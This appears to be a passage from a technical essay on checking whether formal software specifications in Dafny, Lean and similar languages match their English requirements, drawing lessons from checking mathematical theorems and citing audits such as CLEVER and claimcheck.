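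Silent repair seems to be the same problem in software as in mathematics. When the translator in the *claimcheck* experiment could see the requirement, macro recall on Dafny fell from 93.1 to 90.1, the largest drop among the four languages. Programmers know what `sort` should do just as mathematicians know Brouwer's theorem, so hiding the requirement from the translator and using neutral names are just as useful for contracts.

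**Dropped conditions** also occur in software specifications. Amster and colleagues describe a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output is in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the output does not have to contain the same items as the input. The English translation would be "the output is in increasing order", and a reader who knows what sorting means may assume the missing condition without noticing that it is absent. The lessons from mathematics about comparing clause by clause apply directly.

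A software specification can be vacuous in more ways than a theorem can. If no input can satisfy the precondition, every program meets the contract, just as contradictory hypotheses make any theorem true. If the postcondition is impossible, however, no program can meet the contract for a valid input. This can mislead an equivalence check. In the CLEVER audit, Claude proved two pairs of specifications equivalent only because no program could satisfy either specification in the pair. A program that meets the specification rules this out, much as an example that satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses shows that they don't contradict each other.

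A specification can also be so weak that a useless program meets it, like the one for sorting. AlphaVerus, a system that Amster and colleagues describe, checks for this by having a model try to satisfy the specification with a trivial program. This resembles looking for a suspiciously short proof of a theorem, and it is a good addition to a round trip.

**Conventional values** carry over only between specifications in the same language. CLEVER is written in Lean, so its specifications have the usual problem with subtraction of natural numbers, as well as default values for missing list elements. Dafny rejects any expression that might have no meaning. Without the precondition in `remove_front`, it would reject the slice, which would be out of range for an empty array. In Java, a similar mistake usually raises an error when the program runs. A translator's instructions therefore need a separate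 list of conventions for each language.

A successful proof is weaker evidence for a specification than for a theorem. Nobody can prove a false theorem, but a programmer can usually write code that fits a wrong contract, as `remove_front` shows. This is especially likely if the same model writes both the contract and the code from the same misunderstanding. In the CLEVER audit, Claude wrote programs and proved them correct for 34 of the 81 exercises with a faulty specification or helper definition. Software reviewers therefore need a separate check on meaning more than reviewers of well-known theorems do.

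A failed test is also harder to interpret, because the mistake may be in the code or the specification. Monty therefore keeps the best assertion the code satisfies and the best one it violates, and shows the user a case that distinguishes them.

The source text makes the greatest difference to what the comparison can achieve. A published theorem usually has one intended meaning, even if a few conditions are unstated, but a software requirement may leave open a choice that nobody has made. For example, the task in one CLEVER exercise is to return the items in a list that start with a given string. Whether the result has to keep the original order is not specified in the English description, so a specification that requires this and one that does not are both reasonable.

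The task in another exercise is to find a root of a polynomial, and the program must return a rational number. The polynomial *x*³ + 2 has a real root but no rational one, so no program can satisfy the English description as literally written. The reference specification allows an approximate root within a fixed tolerance, which is not in the English description. Every specification the agents wrote required an exact root.

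Translating the specification back into English can reveal such a gap, because the English version will state a tolerance or an order that the requirement lacks. But the translation can't show which version is right, so the reviewer has to ask the person who wants the software, preferably with a concrete case, such as "If the list is *apple, ant*, may the program return *ant, apple*?" Experiments on theorems treat the original statement as the standard, so they provide little evidence of how often reviewers would need to ask.

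Software has an advantage over mathematics because many specifications can be run on examples, while a theorem about all continuous functions cannot. A failed example is better evidence of an error than a model's opinion. But examples can be hard to find. Codeforces has thousands of inputs and answers from years of contests, while a new business requirement may come with none. Some specifications also contain conditions over infinitely many values, which a computer cannot check one by one. Even a large set of tests can miss an error. An earlier study that Sosso and colleagues cite ran automatically generated tests on CLEVER's specifications and flagged only 18 of the 161 entries.

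Mathematics is the poorest guide to how the method handles state and scale. A theorem's variables keep their values throughout, but a Dafny method can change the data it works on. Its contract has to relate the values before and after the call, and the English requirement often doesn't say what must stay the same. In one faulty pair from the Dafny set, the English is "Assign the second integer to the first integer", but the contract swaps the two. Starting from 3 and 8, assignment gives 8 and 8, while a swap gives 8 and 3. In mathematics, a formal statement that is stronger than its source is often acceptable. Here the added requirement contradicts what most programmers would assume, that the second integer keeps its value.

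In real software, the meaning of one contract may also depend on dozens of functions in other files. The closest parallel in mathematics is a theorem that rests on newly written definitions, and the advice to check the definitions first still applies. But the round-trip experiments on software avoid this difficulty. None of the programs in the *claimcheck* Dafny set declares a helper function, and Clover left out 15 of the 50 programs translated from Python because they needed one. Amster and colleagues say their measurements don't cover specifications too long to read in one pass.

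The failed specifications from *Verus-SpecGym* would make a good next test for round trips, because a model made the errors while trying to write correct specifications, and each failed specification comes with a concrete case that proves it wrong. Running a blind round trip and a direct judge on all 527 compiled specifications would show whether the gains on textbook contracts hold on harder problems. It would not show whether they hold for large systems. Testing that would require a collection of real requirements whose specifications span many functions.
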